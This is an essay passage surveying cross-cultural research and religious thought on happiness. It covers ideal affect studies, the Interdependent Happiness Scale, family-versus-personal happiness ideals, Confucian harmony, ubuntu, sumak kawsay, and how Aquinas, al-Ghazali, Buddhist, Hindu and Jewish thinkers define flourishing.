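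Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015), in *Wanting to Maximize the Positive and Minimize the Negative*, studied a related attitude, how much more people want to feel good than bad. They gave handheld computers to 69 European Americans and 68 Chinese Americans, aged 20 to 79, in the San Francisco area. Five times a day for a week, the device prompted participants to rate how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel at that moment. On a five-point scale, European Americans' ideal ratings were 2.59 points higher for positive feelings than for negative ones, compared with 1.90 points higher for Chinese Americans. The two groups did not differ in how much more positive than negative they actually felt.

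Chinese Americans had mixed feelings more often than European Americans. When a European American's negative feelings rose by one point, their positive feelings fell by 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.27 points for Chinese Americans. How people wanted to feel explained a little under a third of this difference. Valuing independence over interdependence explained only a small part of the difference between the groups in how they wanted to feel.

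Chinese Americans differed more among themselves than the two groups differed from each other. Those who answered in Chinese wanted their positive feelings to exceed their negative ones by 1.31 points, while those who answered in English wanted a difference of 2.28 points. Translation may explain this, or the people who chose Chinese may have immigrated more recently.

Sims and colleagues also ran an experiment in the United States and Hong Kong to test whether changing what people aim to feel changes what they do feel. According to Stanford's *European Americans embrace positive feelings, while Chinese prefer a balance of feelings*, participants watched clips from the singing contest *The X Factor* and imagined being the contestants. The researchers told half of them to focus on the positive and not the negative, and the other half to focus on both. Those who focused on the positive had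 fewer mixed feelings during a pleasant clip, but the instruction made no difference when the clip was unpleasant, or both pleasant and unpleasant. People may be able to shut out a little sadness during a pleasant experience by wanting to, but the experiment gives no reason to think this would work during an unpleasant one.

### Reasons to be wary of happiness

Some people go further and distrust happiness. Krys and colleagues draw on a review by Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers, who found four beliefs behind this attitude. One is that happiness brings misfortune. Iranians have sayings that crying follows laughing, and Westerners say "what goes up must come down." Another is that happiness makes people worse, perhaps by making them shallow or distracting them from God. The painter Edvard Munch wanted to keep his sufferings because he thought losing them would destroy his art.

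The other two beliefs concern what people do about happiness. One is that showing it can provoke envy or the evil eye, so people may be wise to hide good news. The other is that pursuing it can make a person selfish, as many Buddhists warn, or worn out. Someone can hold either belief and still be glad to be happy.

It is hard to say how common such beliefs are. Joshanloo and his colleagues wrote a short scale with statements such as "I prefer not to be too joyful, because usually joy is followed by sadness". They found some agreement in each of the more than a dozen countries where they used it, most of them outside the West, but this doesn't tell us how many people are averse to happiness. The finding that 97% want at least a little happiness suggests that few people reject it outright, and that most of the wariness is about having too much, showing it or pursuing it.

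Wariness of happiness is not always cultural. In a sample of 185 British students, Gilbert and colleagues (2012) found that fear of happiness correlated at 0.7 with depression. Joshanloo's later research, which PsyPost reported in *People with unhappy childhoods are more likely to exhibit a fear of happiness*, also links it to early life. He also found that people are far more averse to happiness as pleasure and fun than to happiness as meaning and fulfilment. Someone who tells an adviser "I'd rather not be too happy" may hold a considered view of life or may be ill.

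Aversion to happiness can also distort the surveys. Joshanloo and Weijers, quoted in The Psychologist, point out that a person who dislikes expressing happiness may report less well-being than they otherwise would.

### Whether pursuing happiness pays

The link between wanting to be happy and being happy seems to depend on where people live. For *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being* (2015), Ford, Dmitrieva and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany, Russia and East Asia. Americans who were more motivated to pursue happiness had lower well-being. In Germany, this motivation was not linked to well-being, and in Russia and East Asia it was linked to higher well-being. The researchers attribute these differences to how people pursue happiness. In the more collectivist places, people were more likely to do so by spending time with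 others and helping them, which tends to improve well-being.

The survey can't show that pursuing happiness made Americans less happy, since unhappy Americans may think more about becoming happy. An earlier American experiment makes that effect more plausible. Mauss and colleagues (2011) had some women read an article praising happiness before they watched a happy film, and those women enjoyed the film less than women who had read something else. They seem to have been disappointed at not feeling better. Nobody has shown that the same experiment would have the opposite result in Russia or Japan.

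Social pressure to be happy may matter too. Dejonckheere and colleagues (2022) surveyed 7,443 people in 40 countries and found that those who felt society expected them to be happy and not sad tended to have poorer well-being. The association was stronger in countries with higher average happiness, where a sad person may feel more out of place. This is also a correlation, and people who already feel low may notice such expectations more.

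Krys and colleagues found that countries with higher ideals of happiness had higher alcohol and drug use and more bipolar disorder. The associations with alcohol and drugs faded once the researchers controlled for how WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) each country was, so wealth or some other feature of those countries may explain them. The association with bipolar disorder weakened but remained. Because these data compare countries, they don't show that the people with high ideals are the ones who drink, use drugs or fall ill.

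### More happiness as a goal

Most people would like to be happier than they are, so governments and therapists who try to make people happier are generally not working against their wishes. But it is a mistake to assume that everyone wants to be as happy as possible. Krys and colleagues give the example of Japanese schoolchildren, who reported lower life satisfaction than children elsewhere but were still above the midpoint of the scale. The OECD urged Japan to deal with the problem without considering that Japanese people might have a lower ideal. If two populations both average 6.5 for life satisfaction, but one's ideal is 7.5 and the other's is 6.5, only the first is less satisfied than it wants to be.

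More happiness may also mean giving up something else. Across 132 countries, those with higher life satisfaction tended to have a lower average sense of meaning (a correlation of −0.33). This doesn't show that people lose meaning as they become happier. But a single satisfaction score can rise while other things people care about fall, so whoever sets the goal should check them separately.

A serious objection to taking people's own ideals as the target is that people get used to what they can have, and those who have lived with poverty or illness may learn to hope for little. The climate explanation strengthens this objection to Krys and colleagues' view. If low ideals result from centuries of hardship, they are a poor reason to leave anyone at 6.5. But if they come from a considered view, such as the belief that sadness belongs in a good life, overriding them would impose someone else's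 idea of how to live. Average ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers might be able to do so by asking people why they would stop at 6.5 and whether they would still stop there if their circumstances were easier.

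## Happiness as harmony with family and community

If the woman with the job offer can't call herself happy while her parents are struggling, her happiness is partly a state of her relationships. Japanese psychologists have turned this idea into a questionnaire, and versions of the idea appear in Confucian, southern African and Andean thought.

Yukiko Uchida of Kyoto University and Shinobu Kitayama asked American and Japanese students for words they connected with happiness, and had other students sort the words into groups. Judges rated 98% of the American words as socially desirable, but only 70% of the Japanese ones. The rest of the Japanese words concerned detachment or the fear of disturbing harmony. American students placed pleasant feelings close to personal achievement, while Japanese students placed them close to getting on with others.

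### The Interdependent Happiness Scale

The Interdependent Happiness Scale, which Hitokoto and Uchida (2025) explain in *協調的幸福感尺度*, a short guide for researchers, turns the Japanese pattern into nine statements. People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 9 to 45. The statements fall into three groups:

| Part of the scale | Sample statements |
|---|---|
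| Harmony with others | "I believe that I and those around me are happy"; "I make significant others happy" |
| Quiet contentment | "Although it is quite average, I live a stable life"; "I do not have any major concerns or anxieties" |
| Being no worse off than others | "I believe I have achieved the same standard of living as those around me" |

Someone with an ordinary job, a steady home and few quarrels could agree with all three parts of the Interdependent Happiness Scale and still hesitate over "The conditions of my life are excellent", from the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The third part, on ordinariness, can puzzle English speakers, because a woman much richer than her neighbours might deny having "the same" standard of living as those around her. The Japanese wording is closer to having secured an ordinary standard, so she could agree with it.

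Hitokoto and Uchida's team wrote 29 statements to measure happiness as harmony with others and tested them on just over 200 Japanese students. They kept nine, and students' total scores on these were similar when they answered again two weeks later (a correlation of 0.76). People with higher scores were also more satisfied with their lives (0.61) and their friendships (0.64). Scores were only weakly linked to seeing oneself as interdependent (0.14), so people who value harmony don't necessarily have it.

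They also tested whether the scale helps predict well-being beyond self-esteem, a strong predictor in Western samples. Among 287 Japanese students, interdependent happiness predicted well-being better than self-esteem did (standardised coefficients of 0.57 and 0.37). Among 102 American students, self-esteem had the larger coefficient (0.52 against 0.40), though the difference could be due to chance. A survey of about 1,080 working adults in Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United States used only three of the scale's statements, and interdependent happiness predicted life satisfaction better than self-esteem did in all four countries. The scale's creators describe its link with overall happiness as stronger in Asia than in the West, but in this survey that link did not differ significantly between the countries.

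Within Japan, a sample of 3,058 graduates of one private university showed a closer link between interdependent happiness and life satisfaction in people who had grown up in more collectivist prefectures. Results for the Interdependent Happiness Scale outside the four original countries are mixed. In *Psychometric Qualities Evaluation of the Interdependent Happiness Scale*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) describe earlier tests as inconsistent, though their own data from 812 students in Malaysia, the Philippines and India supported the scale's three-part structure.

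### An American and a Japanese scale in 63 countries

Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness around the world*, gave the Japanese scale and an American one, the Subjective Happiness Scale, to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. One of the American scale's four questions asks people whether they are more or less happy than most of their peers, so being happier than others raises the score. On the Japanese scale, being as happy as others is enough for a high score.

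The researchers compared how reliable the scales were, meaning how consistently people answered the different items. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.70. These are the averages for seven of their regions:

| Region | American scale | Japanese scale |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| English-speaking countries outside Europe | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| East Asia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
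| Latin America | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| South and South-East Asia | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Middle East | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Africa | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Across all 63 countries, both scales had an average reliability of 0.84, but the American scale's reliability varied far more. It reached 0.94 in the United Kingdom and fell below 0.70 in Senegal, India, Pakistan and Uganda, while the Japanese scale's never fell below 0.74. The American scale was more reliable in countries culturally closer to the United States (a correlation of 0.57), but the Japanese scale's reliability was not linked to cultural closeness. Gardiner and colleagues therefore suggest that interdependent happiness may be the more universal concept.

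That conclusion depends partly on one awkward question. The American scale's fourth item describes people who are generally not very happy, and respondents rate how well the description fits them, so a high rating means low happiness. In Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan, answers to this item were almost unrelated to answers to the other three, and it was the weakest item even in the United States. The Japanese scale has no reversed item. It is also more than twice as long, which raises this kind of reliability. On a measure that doesn't increase with scale length, the American scale did better on average (0.77 against 0.64), and both scored 0.55 in Africa.

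Both scales were least reliable in the five African countries, and Gardiner and colleagues suspect that each misses something important there, though they can't say what. They extend this doubt to the Middle East, but the Japanese scale did well there. Reliability also varied within Africa, and the American scale was about as reliable in South Africa (0.88) as in the United States (0.87). Reliability shows only that people answer consistently, so even a perfectly reliable scale could leave out God, ancestors or land.

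Asking people to define happiness themselves avoids that problem. Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016) did this in 12 countries in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*. Family made up 16% of all the answers, harmony or balance 12% and satisfaction 7%. However, much of the harmony people described was inner harmony, which a person could have without family or community.

### Whether people put family first

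Krys, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Family First*, compared the happiness people want for a person with the happiness they want for that person's family. In their 49-country survey of ideal life satisfaction, participants also rated the ideal person on the Interdependent Happiness Scale, then rated that person's family on both scales, with statements such as "Your family is satisfied with its life". The researchers subtracted each personal rating from the matching family rating, which removes much of the effect of people's habits in using rating scales.

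The average ideal level of happiness was higher for the family than for the person in 48 of the 49 countries, and the gap was statistically significant in about three-quarters of them. The average effect size was small (d = 0.20 on both scales). For life satisfaction, d ranged from −0.02 in Ghana to 0.48 in Taiwan, where the average ideal was 6.61 out of 9 for the family and 5.93 for the person. Individualism did not predict which countries had larger gaps. The gap was larger in the Netherlands (0.38 of a point) and Canada (0.32) than in Pakistan (0.27), and it was almost zero in Colombia and France.

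Krys and colleagues found that a better predictor was how easily people in a society can leave relationships and form new ones, which is called relational mobility. Where relational mobility is low, as in much of East Asia, people may care more about family happiness because they can't easily leave an unhappy family. Across the 22 countries with data, the correlation was about −0.45. The researchers had predicted this link, but it only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of about thirty correlations they tested.

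The study's title overstates what its design can show, because participants did not have to choose between their own happiness and their family's. Someone could rate the ideal family's happiness at 8 and the ideal person's at 7.5 and still take a job abroad, away from their family. Krys and colleagues concede that people's real wishes may be more selfish than their ideals.

### Whether individualist countries still come out happier

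People in individualist countries usually report higher life satisfaction, and researchers have often taken this to mean that individualism makes people happier. In *Putting the 'We' in Well-being*, Krys, Zelenski and colleagues tested whether this result depends on how well-being is measured. They asked 2,036 students in 12 countries to rate their own life satisfaction and interdependent happiness, and then their families'. They measured each country's individualism by averaging its students' answers to questions about how independent they were.

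| What students rated | Correlation with individualism | Share of variation that is between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Own life satisfaction | 0.85 | 15% |
| Family's life satisfaction | 0.81 | 5% |
| Own interdependent happiness | 0.54 | 8% |
| Family's interdependent happiness | 0.35 | 2% |

Asking about the family instead of the person barely changed the correlation. Asking about harmony instead of satisfaction lowered it, and the last two correlations in the table are not statistically significant. But with only 12 countries, the true correlation behind the 0.35 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Families' interdependent happiness also differs so little between countries that it leaves hardly any variation for individualism to explain. Collectivism did not predict higher scores on any of the four measures. Mexican and Colombian students described themselves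 as highly independent, so "individualist" does not mean "Western" here.

A larger comparison, *Personal Life Satisfaction as a Measure of Societal Happiness* (2020), covered 13,009 people in 50 countries. Personal life satisfaction again rose with individualism, while the other three measures mostly had no significant correlation with it. The lead of individualist countries therefore shrinks or disappears on measures of harmony, but collectivist countries don't overtake them.

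Krys, Haas and colleagues (2022), in *Introduction to a Culturally Sensitive Measure of Well-Being*, proposed combining the four measures, weighting each in proportion to how highly a country's people rate it for the ideal person. In practice the weights hardly differ between countries. Based on the ideals in the 49-country survey, a family's interdependent happiness would count for 27% of the total in Japan and 25% in Germany. Someone who scored 5 on both satisfaction measures and 6 on both harmony measures would get 5.52 with the Japanese weights and 5.49 with the German ones. Krys and colleagues call the improvement slight.

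The 49- and 50-country papers use data from the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Krys, Teyssier and colleagues (2026) released the data in *Happiness Meanders* and explained that collaborators recruited whoever was available through academic networks between 2017 and 2019. Most participants were students, who were probably describing the families they grew up in, and their parents might have described those families differently.

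### Harmony in Confucian texts

One statement on the Japanese scale is "I can do what I want without causing problems for other people", which makes harmony sound like an absence of friction. Gallup's questions about balance and harmony also concern how a life feels to the person living it. Classical Confucian writers had a more demanding idea of harmony. In the *Zuo Commentary*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BCE, the minister Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances fish with vinegar, salt and plums. A minister who agrees with everything his ruler says is like a cook who flavours water with more water, which nobody would want. Harmony requires the minister to point out what is wrong with a plan the ruler likes. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, praises the noble person for harmonising without conforming.

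People learn harmony first at home. The philosopher Mencius listed three joys of the noble person, which included having living parents and brothers free from trouble but not ruling the world. The *Analects* tells children not to travel far while their parents are alive, and to have a definite destination if they do travel. A strict reader would tell the woman with the job offer to stay. A more lenient one would point out that the second half of the saying allows her to go, provided her parents know where she is and why. If they were wrong to object, she could say so, since the *Analects* also tells children to gently correct their parents.

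In the mid-2000s the Chinese leadership under Hu Jintao made a "harmonious society" an official goal, which covered reducing inequality as well as keeping order. Chinese internet users soon began to say, ironically, that censored posts had been "harmonised". In Yan Ying's terms, this censorship produced uniformity rather than harmony, because harmony requires differing views.

### Ubuntu

Ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa, means roughly "humanity" or "humaneness". People often explain it with a proverb, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, someone becomes a person in the full sense by sharing, welcoming others and taking part in their lives. A rich man who shuts his door on his neighbours has failed to become one, however satisfied he feels. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, in *No Future Without Forgiveness*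 (1999), called social harmony the greatest good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has developed the idea of ubuntu into a moral theory in which right actions honour relationships of shared identity and goodwill.

Ubuntu is an old word, but its use as the name of a philosophy is fairly new. Christian Gade traced it through written sources back to 1846 and found that writers before 1950 used it for a good quality in a person. Writers began to call it a philosophy or an ethic only later, and first explained it with the proverb between 1993 and 1995, as South Africa was leaving apartheid. The interim constitution of 1993 referred to a need for "ubuntu but not for victimisation", and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Tutu chaired, could grant amnesty to people who confessed to political crimes. Ubuntu had become a reason for the state to ask victims to give up prosecutions.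 The family of Steve Biko, an activist who died after police beat him in custody, challenged the amnesty in court and lost.

### Sumak kawsay and buen vivir

*Sumak kawsay* is Kichwa for living well or living fully, and Spanish speakers usually translate it as *buen vivir*. The community in which a person lives well includes the land, water and animals as well as relatives and neighbours. Living well depends on practices such as *ayni*, in which households return each other's help, and *minga*, in which a whole village works on a shared task. The Kichwa writer Carlos Viteri Gualinga argued in 2002 that his people had no concept of development as a linear progression from a poor earlier state to a better later one. Measuring ideal levels of life satisfaction fits awkwardly with this way of thinking, because it treats each person as having a score to raise.

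Ecuador's 2008 constitution made *sumak kawsay* a national goal and gave legal rights to nature. Bolivia's 2009 constitution adopted the Aymara counterpart, *suma qamaña*. Both governments then wrote the idea into development plans. Ecuador's government under Rafael Correa paid for schools and clinics partly with oil revenue, and in 2013 it decided to allow drilling in part of the Yasuní rainforest that it had earlier offered to leave untouched. Many Indigenous organisations saw this as a betrayal. Scholars disagree about whether *sumak kawsay* was a general doctrine before Indigenous intellectuals and their allies began writing about it around the 1990s, or whether these writers gathered scattered older practices, such as exchanging labour at harvest, under one name.

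### Who makes the sacrifices

Harmony can require more sacrifice from some members of a family than from others. The Confucian *Book of Rites* says that a woman follows her father when young, her husband when married and her son when widowed. If the woman with the job offer has a brother, her family may never have asked him to stay. She might turn down the job, see that her parents are content and agree that "I make significant others happy", and her high score would count as well-being. Japanese women score higher than men on the scale. They may have closer relationships, or they may score higher because they do work that their families expect of them. Young people can make similar sacrifices when their parents choose their studies or spouses.

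Krys and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how far they idealised family over personal happiness, which suggests that women aren't the only ones who believe in the ideal. But the finding doesn't show who makes sacrifices for it. One member's score for the whole family can't show that either, so researchers would need to ask the daughter, her brother and both parents separately.

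Defenders of relational ideals reply that one-sided sacrifice is a failure of harmony by the traditions' own standards. Harmony, like a good soup, needs a balance of ingredients, and a person who lives off his sister's labour isn't showing ubuntu. Courts have sometimes agreed. In 2004 South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down a customary rule favouring male heirs, under which two young sisters' grandfather stood to inherit their dead father's property. In the same judgment, the judges praised ubuntu as a healthy communal tradition. This reply works best where people who object to their own culture's customs can get a hearing. A daughter who depends on her parents for a home may not be able to object, even gently.

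### Whether the contrast with the West is overstated

In World Values Survey data from 60 countries, people in every country rated family the most important of six areas of life, ahead of friends, leisure, work, religion and politics. Its average rating was 1.10 on a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). In *Family First*, country accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people idealised family over personal happiness. Krys and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the usual view that collectivists put family first and individualists don't.

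One reply is that a scale can't show differences among people when almost all of them give the top answer. Even in the little variation that remained, people rated family slightly more important in countries whose cultures stress people's ties to their groups (a correlation of 0.56). The other reply is that being close to one's family is different from being obliged to it. A Dutch daughter who expects to phone every Sunday and a Taiwanese daughter who expects to move back home may both call family very important. Neither the importance ratings nor the ideal-person questions covered what a family may demand of its members.

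## What religious traditions count as flourishing

For a religious woman, the choice between a job abroad and her ageing parents may also depend on what she believes God wants. The Ten Commandments tell Jews and Christians to honour their parents, and the Qur'an tells Muslims to be good to theirs. A believer could therefore be content with a choice that is wrong by the standards of her religion. Questionnaires record how people see their own lives, but many religious thinkers have held that people can be mistaken about what is good for them.

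### The highest good

The Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), whose *Summa Theologica* is a standard work of Catholic theology, defined happiness as attaining the perfect good. He thought only God is the perfect good, so perfect happiness consists in seeing God directly. In *Of the Attainment of Happiness*, part of the *Summa*, he also described an imperfect happiness that consists in living virtuously.

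The Persian theologian al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111) left a prestigious post in Baghdad in 1095 because he had decided that serving corrupt rulers endangered his prospects in the afterlife, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* (2007). In *The Alchemy of Happiness* he argues that each human faculty delights in what God made it for, as the eye does in beautiful things. The soul's highest function is to perceive truth, and it enjoys knowledge more when the thing known is greater. An astronomer gets more pleasure from his knowledge than a chess player does, and since nothing is greater than God, knowing God brings the most happiness. Al-Ghazali compares a person who has lost the desire for this knowledge to someone who prefers eating clay to bread.

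In the sermon that Buddhist tradition regards as his first, the Buddha teaches that life involves *dukkha*, usually translated as suffering, and that craving causes it. People cling to pleasures, to their own existence and to the idea of a fixed self, though all of these change. The highest good in Buddhism is nirvana, the end of craving and of the cycle of rebirth, which does not depend on a creator God.

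Hindu writers often list four aims of life: *dharma* (duty and right conduct), *artha* (wealth and power), *kama* (pleasure, especially love) and *moksha* (liberation from rebirth). Most Hindu philosophers rank *moksha* highest but still count the others as real goods. The *Kama Sutra* says that duty should generally come before wealth, and wealth before pleasure, except that kings and courtesans should put wealth first. On this ranking, a woman's salary from a job abroad is worth having, but her duty to her parents would normally outweigh it.

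The Jewish philosopher and legal scholar Maimonides (1138–1204) ends his *Guide of the Perplexed* by ranking four kinds of perfection from lowest to highest: possessions, bodily health, good character and knowledge of God. He thinks someone who reaches knowledge of God will go on to imitate God's kindness and justice. Many other rabbis put keeping the commandments ahead of philosophical knowledge.

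### Whether people can have it in this life

Aquinas holds that no one can be perfectly happy in this life, because everyone suffers from ignorance, unruly desires and bodily ills, and everyone wants to keep the good things they have but loses them at death. People can have imperfect happiness now, but can lose it by falling into vice. Misfortune alone can't destroy it, because bearing trials well is itself a virtuous act. Al-Ghazali thinks people can attain more of the highest good in this life, since the soul can gain knowledge of God before death and keep adding to it afterward.

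Buddhists and Hindus disagree among themselves about whether a person can be liberated before death. According to early Buddhist texts, the Buddha attained nirvana in his thirties and went on teaching for decades. But Shinran (1173–1263), who founded one of Japan's largest Buddhist schools, thought that people in a corrupt age could not free themselves by their own efforts and had to trust the Buddha Amida to bring them to his Pure Land after death. Among Hindus, the philosopher Shankara taught that liberation is the knowledge that one's true self is identical with *Brahman*, the ultimate reality, so a person can attain it while alive. Ramanuja, a later philosopher, held that the self remains distinct from God and reaches him only after death, through devotion.

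### What suffering is for

Al-Ghazali describes a man who loses interest in the world and sinks into gloom. A doctor diagnoses melancholy and prescribes a remedy, and an astrologer blames the planets. Al-Ghazali thinks both may be right about the immediate cause but miss the purpose, which is that God wants the man to turn to him. A clinician using a depression questionnaire would agree with the doctor. A family that accepts al-Ghazali's interpretation might leave a sick man untreated, but al-Ghazali doesn't need to reject treatment, because he believes God works through ordinary causes.

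Early Buddhists held that suffering has a cause but no purpose, and they aimed to end it. One discourse compares physical pain to being hit by an arrow, and the grief and resentment that follow it to being hit by a second arrow. A trained person feels only the physical pain. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a central Hindu scripture, the god Krishna similarly tells the warrior Arjuna to endure pleasure and pain because they come and go.

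The rabbis of the Talmud, the main collection of early Jewish law and debate, disagreed about suffering. Some thought God sent "sufferings of love" to people he favoured. But in a story from the same discussion, Rabbi Yohanan visits a sick colleague and asks whether his sufferings are dear to him. "Neither they nor their reward," the man answers, and Rabbi Yohanan takes his hand and raises him up.

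### The place of pleasant feelings

In most of these accounts, pleasant feelings matter but are not the goal. In the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas says that delight is necessary for happiness in the way that heat is necessary for fire. People feel delight because they have attained something good, so the good thing ranks above the feeling. The *Katha Upanishad*, an ancient Hindu text, distinguishes the good from the pleasant and says that the wise choose the good. In one early Buddhist discourse, the monk Sariputta calls nirvana happiness, and another monk asks how it can be, since nothing is felt there. Sariputta answers that this is exactly why it is happiness, though such a state would score zero on a survey that adds up pleasant feelings.

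Jeanne Tsai, whose work on ideal affect compared Americans with East Asians, has also studied religion. In 2007 she, Felicity Miao and Emma Seppala compared the feelings that Christians and Buddhists wanted to have, and then the feelings that their books recommended. To compare the books, the team used software to find words for excited and calm feelings, and trained readers then judged whether each passage encouraged those feelings, discouraged them or did neither (Tsai, Koopmann-Holm et al., 2013, *The Religious Shaping of Feeling*).

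Words for excitement and calm were equally common in translations of the Gospels and of Buddhist scriptures such as the Heart Sutra, but the Gospels encouraged excitement more. Best-selling Christian self-help books encouraged excitement more and calm less than Buddhist ones. Christians themselves also valued excitement more and calm less than Buddhists did. Both groups wanted to feel more positive than negative, and they differed less clearly over unpleasant feelings.

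In a later account, Tsai and her co-authors give the direction of these differences but not their size, so the differences may be modest. The choice of books also matters. One of the Christian examples is by Joel Osteen, an American megachurch pastor who urges readers to say they are excited about their future, whereas a Trappist monk or a Quaker might recommend silence.

What scriptures recommend may have little effect on the emotions believers express. Chen and Huang (2019), in *Christians and Buddhists Are Comparably Happy on Twitter*, analysed 100 tweets from each of 10,000 American followers of popular Christian accounts and 10,000 followers of popular Buddhist ones. Positive emotion words made up 8.20% of the Christians' words and 7.51% of the Buddhists', a difference the researchers call negligible (d of about 0.2). The difference between the scriptures was large and in the opposite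 direction, with more positive words in the Buddhist texts than in the Bible (d of about 1.4). But people can follow an account without sharing its faith, and the feelings they express in tweets may not be the ones they value.

An experiment gives better evidence that religious practice can change what people want to feel. Koopmann-Holm, Sze and colleagues (2013), in *Buddhist-inspired meditation increases the value of calm*, randomly assigned people to meditation classes, an improvisational theatre class or no class. After eight weeks the meditators valued calm more than the others did, but they did not feel calmer. Their desire for excitement did not change. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the meditators already valued calm more when they started. But the study was American, and eight weeks of meditation is a small part of what a practising Buddhist does.

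### Why a good life may depend on what is true

Aquinas argued that perfect happiness cannot be lost, because no one can be perfectly happy without being sure that their happiness will last. If someone were sure but wrong, they would hold a false belief, which he counted as an evil for the mind, so they would not be truly happy, however they felt.

Other traditions also tie well-being to understanding reality correctly. Al-Ghazali values the knowledge of God because its object is God, so a man absorbed in a pleasant fantasy about God would be like someone eating clay instead of food. Buddhists hold that someone who is content because he expects his youth and marriage to last has misunderstood the world and will suffer for it. Shankara's followers compare ordinary life to the fear of someone who mistakes a rope for a snake.

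Suppose a nun rates her life satisfaction at 9 out of 10 and says she feels close to God. If God exists, Aquinas would say that she has begun to share in the highest good. If God does not exist, she is mistaken about the centre of her life, and by Aquinas's standard her happiness is defective. She would give the same answers either way. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart by adding questions about meaning or peace, because her answers would describe only her state of mind, and Aquinas's standard also depends on whether God exists.

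Someone who thinks well-being is satisfaction with one's life could reply that her life is going well either way. But the worry also arises outside religion. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that many would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just seem to do them. Feelings may still be evidence of a good life. On Aquinas's account, delight always comes with attaining the highest good, but many other things cause delight too.

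### Scales built within a tradition

Researchers can capture a tradition's view of flourishing more closely by drawing their questions from its own ideas. Sahdra, Shaver and Brown (2010) based their Nonattachment Scale on the Buddhist idea of letting go. Non-Buddhists can also agree with its statements, such as those on releasing past regrets. The scale therefore measures something Buddhists value, whether or not Buddhism is true.

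Some scales measure a state of mind that a culture prizes. *The Construction of Positive Social Psychology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes "peace of mind", a moderately pleasant state that some scholars consider the Chinese view of well-being, and traces it to Taoist classics that recommend stillness. As with calm, this origin doesn't show that Chinese people in general want peace of mind more than others do.

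Other scales measure belief or devotion. The Psychological Measure of Islamic Religiousness (Abu-Raiya et al., 2008) covers belief in God and the afterlife, and practices such as avoiding alcohol. Researchers can use it to test whether devout Muslims report better lives, but the scale itself doesn't measure well-being. Half of the twenty statements in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale, which American psychologists published in the early 1980s, concern a person's relationship with God. An atheist will score low on that half however well his life is going.

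Testing such scales is a further problem. *The Three Teachings of East Asia (TTEA) Inventory* measures agreement with Confucian, Buddhist and Taoist ideas. Its developers expected people who accepted the more restrictive and self-denying Confucian teachings to have lower well-being, and people with Buddhist or Taoist beliefs to have more peace of mind and life satisfaction. These predictions are reasonable, but a Confucian who thinks self-denial is part of living well could object that the researchers had decided what well-being was before they asked about his beliefs.

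Scales of this kind also make comparison harder. A nonattachment scale and a closeness-to-God scale measure different things, so no one can use their scores to work out whether Buddhists or Christians are flourishing more.

### Whether a non-believer can flourish

Aquinas thought people could gain imperfect happiness by their natural powers, so a virtuous atheist could have a good life of a limited kind. He thought they could share in perfect happiness only if God transformed their nature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* explains. Aquinas did not think needing God's help made humans worse off than animals, which can reach their lesser good unaided. He compared humans to a person who can become perfectly healthy with medicine, and animals to one who needs no medicine but can become only fairly healthy.

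Maimonides ruled that non-Jews have a share in the world to come if they keep seven basic laws, including the bans on murder and theft, because God commanded them through Moses. Keeping them on the basis of reason alone is not enough. Earlier rabbis had disagreed about whether non-Jews could have a share at all.

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna says that people who worship other gods with faith are really worshipping him, which is generous to other believers but offers less to an atheist. When a layman asked how to be happy in this life, the Buddha recommended hard work, looking after one's property, good friends and living within one's means. Anyone could follow that advice. For happiness in future lives, he added faith, virtue, generosity and wisdom.

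### Whether secular well-being is only part of the subject

If salvation is the highest good, researchers who measure health, income and satisfaction may be studying the less important part of well-being. Al-Ghazali thought this life mattered very little compared with the next, except that it determines what the next will be like. On that view, a government that raised average life satisfaction from 6 to 7 while its people lost their faith would have harmed them. This objection is hard to answer with data, because researchers can't measure well-being after death.

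One reply is to look for goods that people need whatever they think of salvation. Al-Ghazali himself named five things that religious law should protect because well-being in this world depends on them: religion, life, intellect, offspring and property. A secular official would accept the last four and could accept religion as freedom of worship. Waldorf finds common ground in Aquinas too, arguing in *Thomas Aquinas's Political Science* that Aquinas's case for virtue as the best of this life's goods is strictly philosophical, because it rests on features of happiness such as self-sufficiency and continuity and not on revelation.

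The Jesuit theologian Henri de Lubac's reading of Aquinas may pose a problem for this reply. In *Duplex Hominis Beatitudo*, de Lubac denied that Aquinas's "twofold happiness" gave people a second, purely natural final goal. If de Lubac is right, imperfect happiness is an incomplete version of the perfect kind, and a person who attains only the imperfect kind has not reached their final goal. Catholics and atheists could then agree that health and virtue are good but disagree about whether they are enough.

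Some believers reject the search for common ground because they think the shared goods change in value when people pursue them for their own sake. On this view, property that distracts its owner from God is a harm, even though it appears on both lists. Aquinas quotes Augustine, the fifth-century bishop, as saying that someone who knows God is no happier for knowing other things as well. Some atheists also reject the search. They think there is no salvation, so a person who gives up love or a career for it has simply lost something, and a measure that credited the sacrifice would be wrong.

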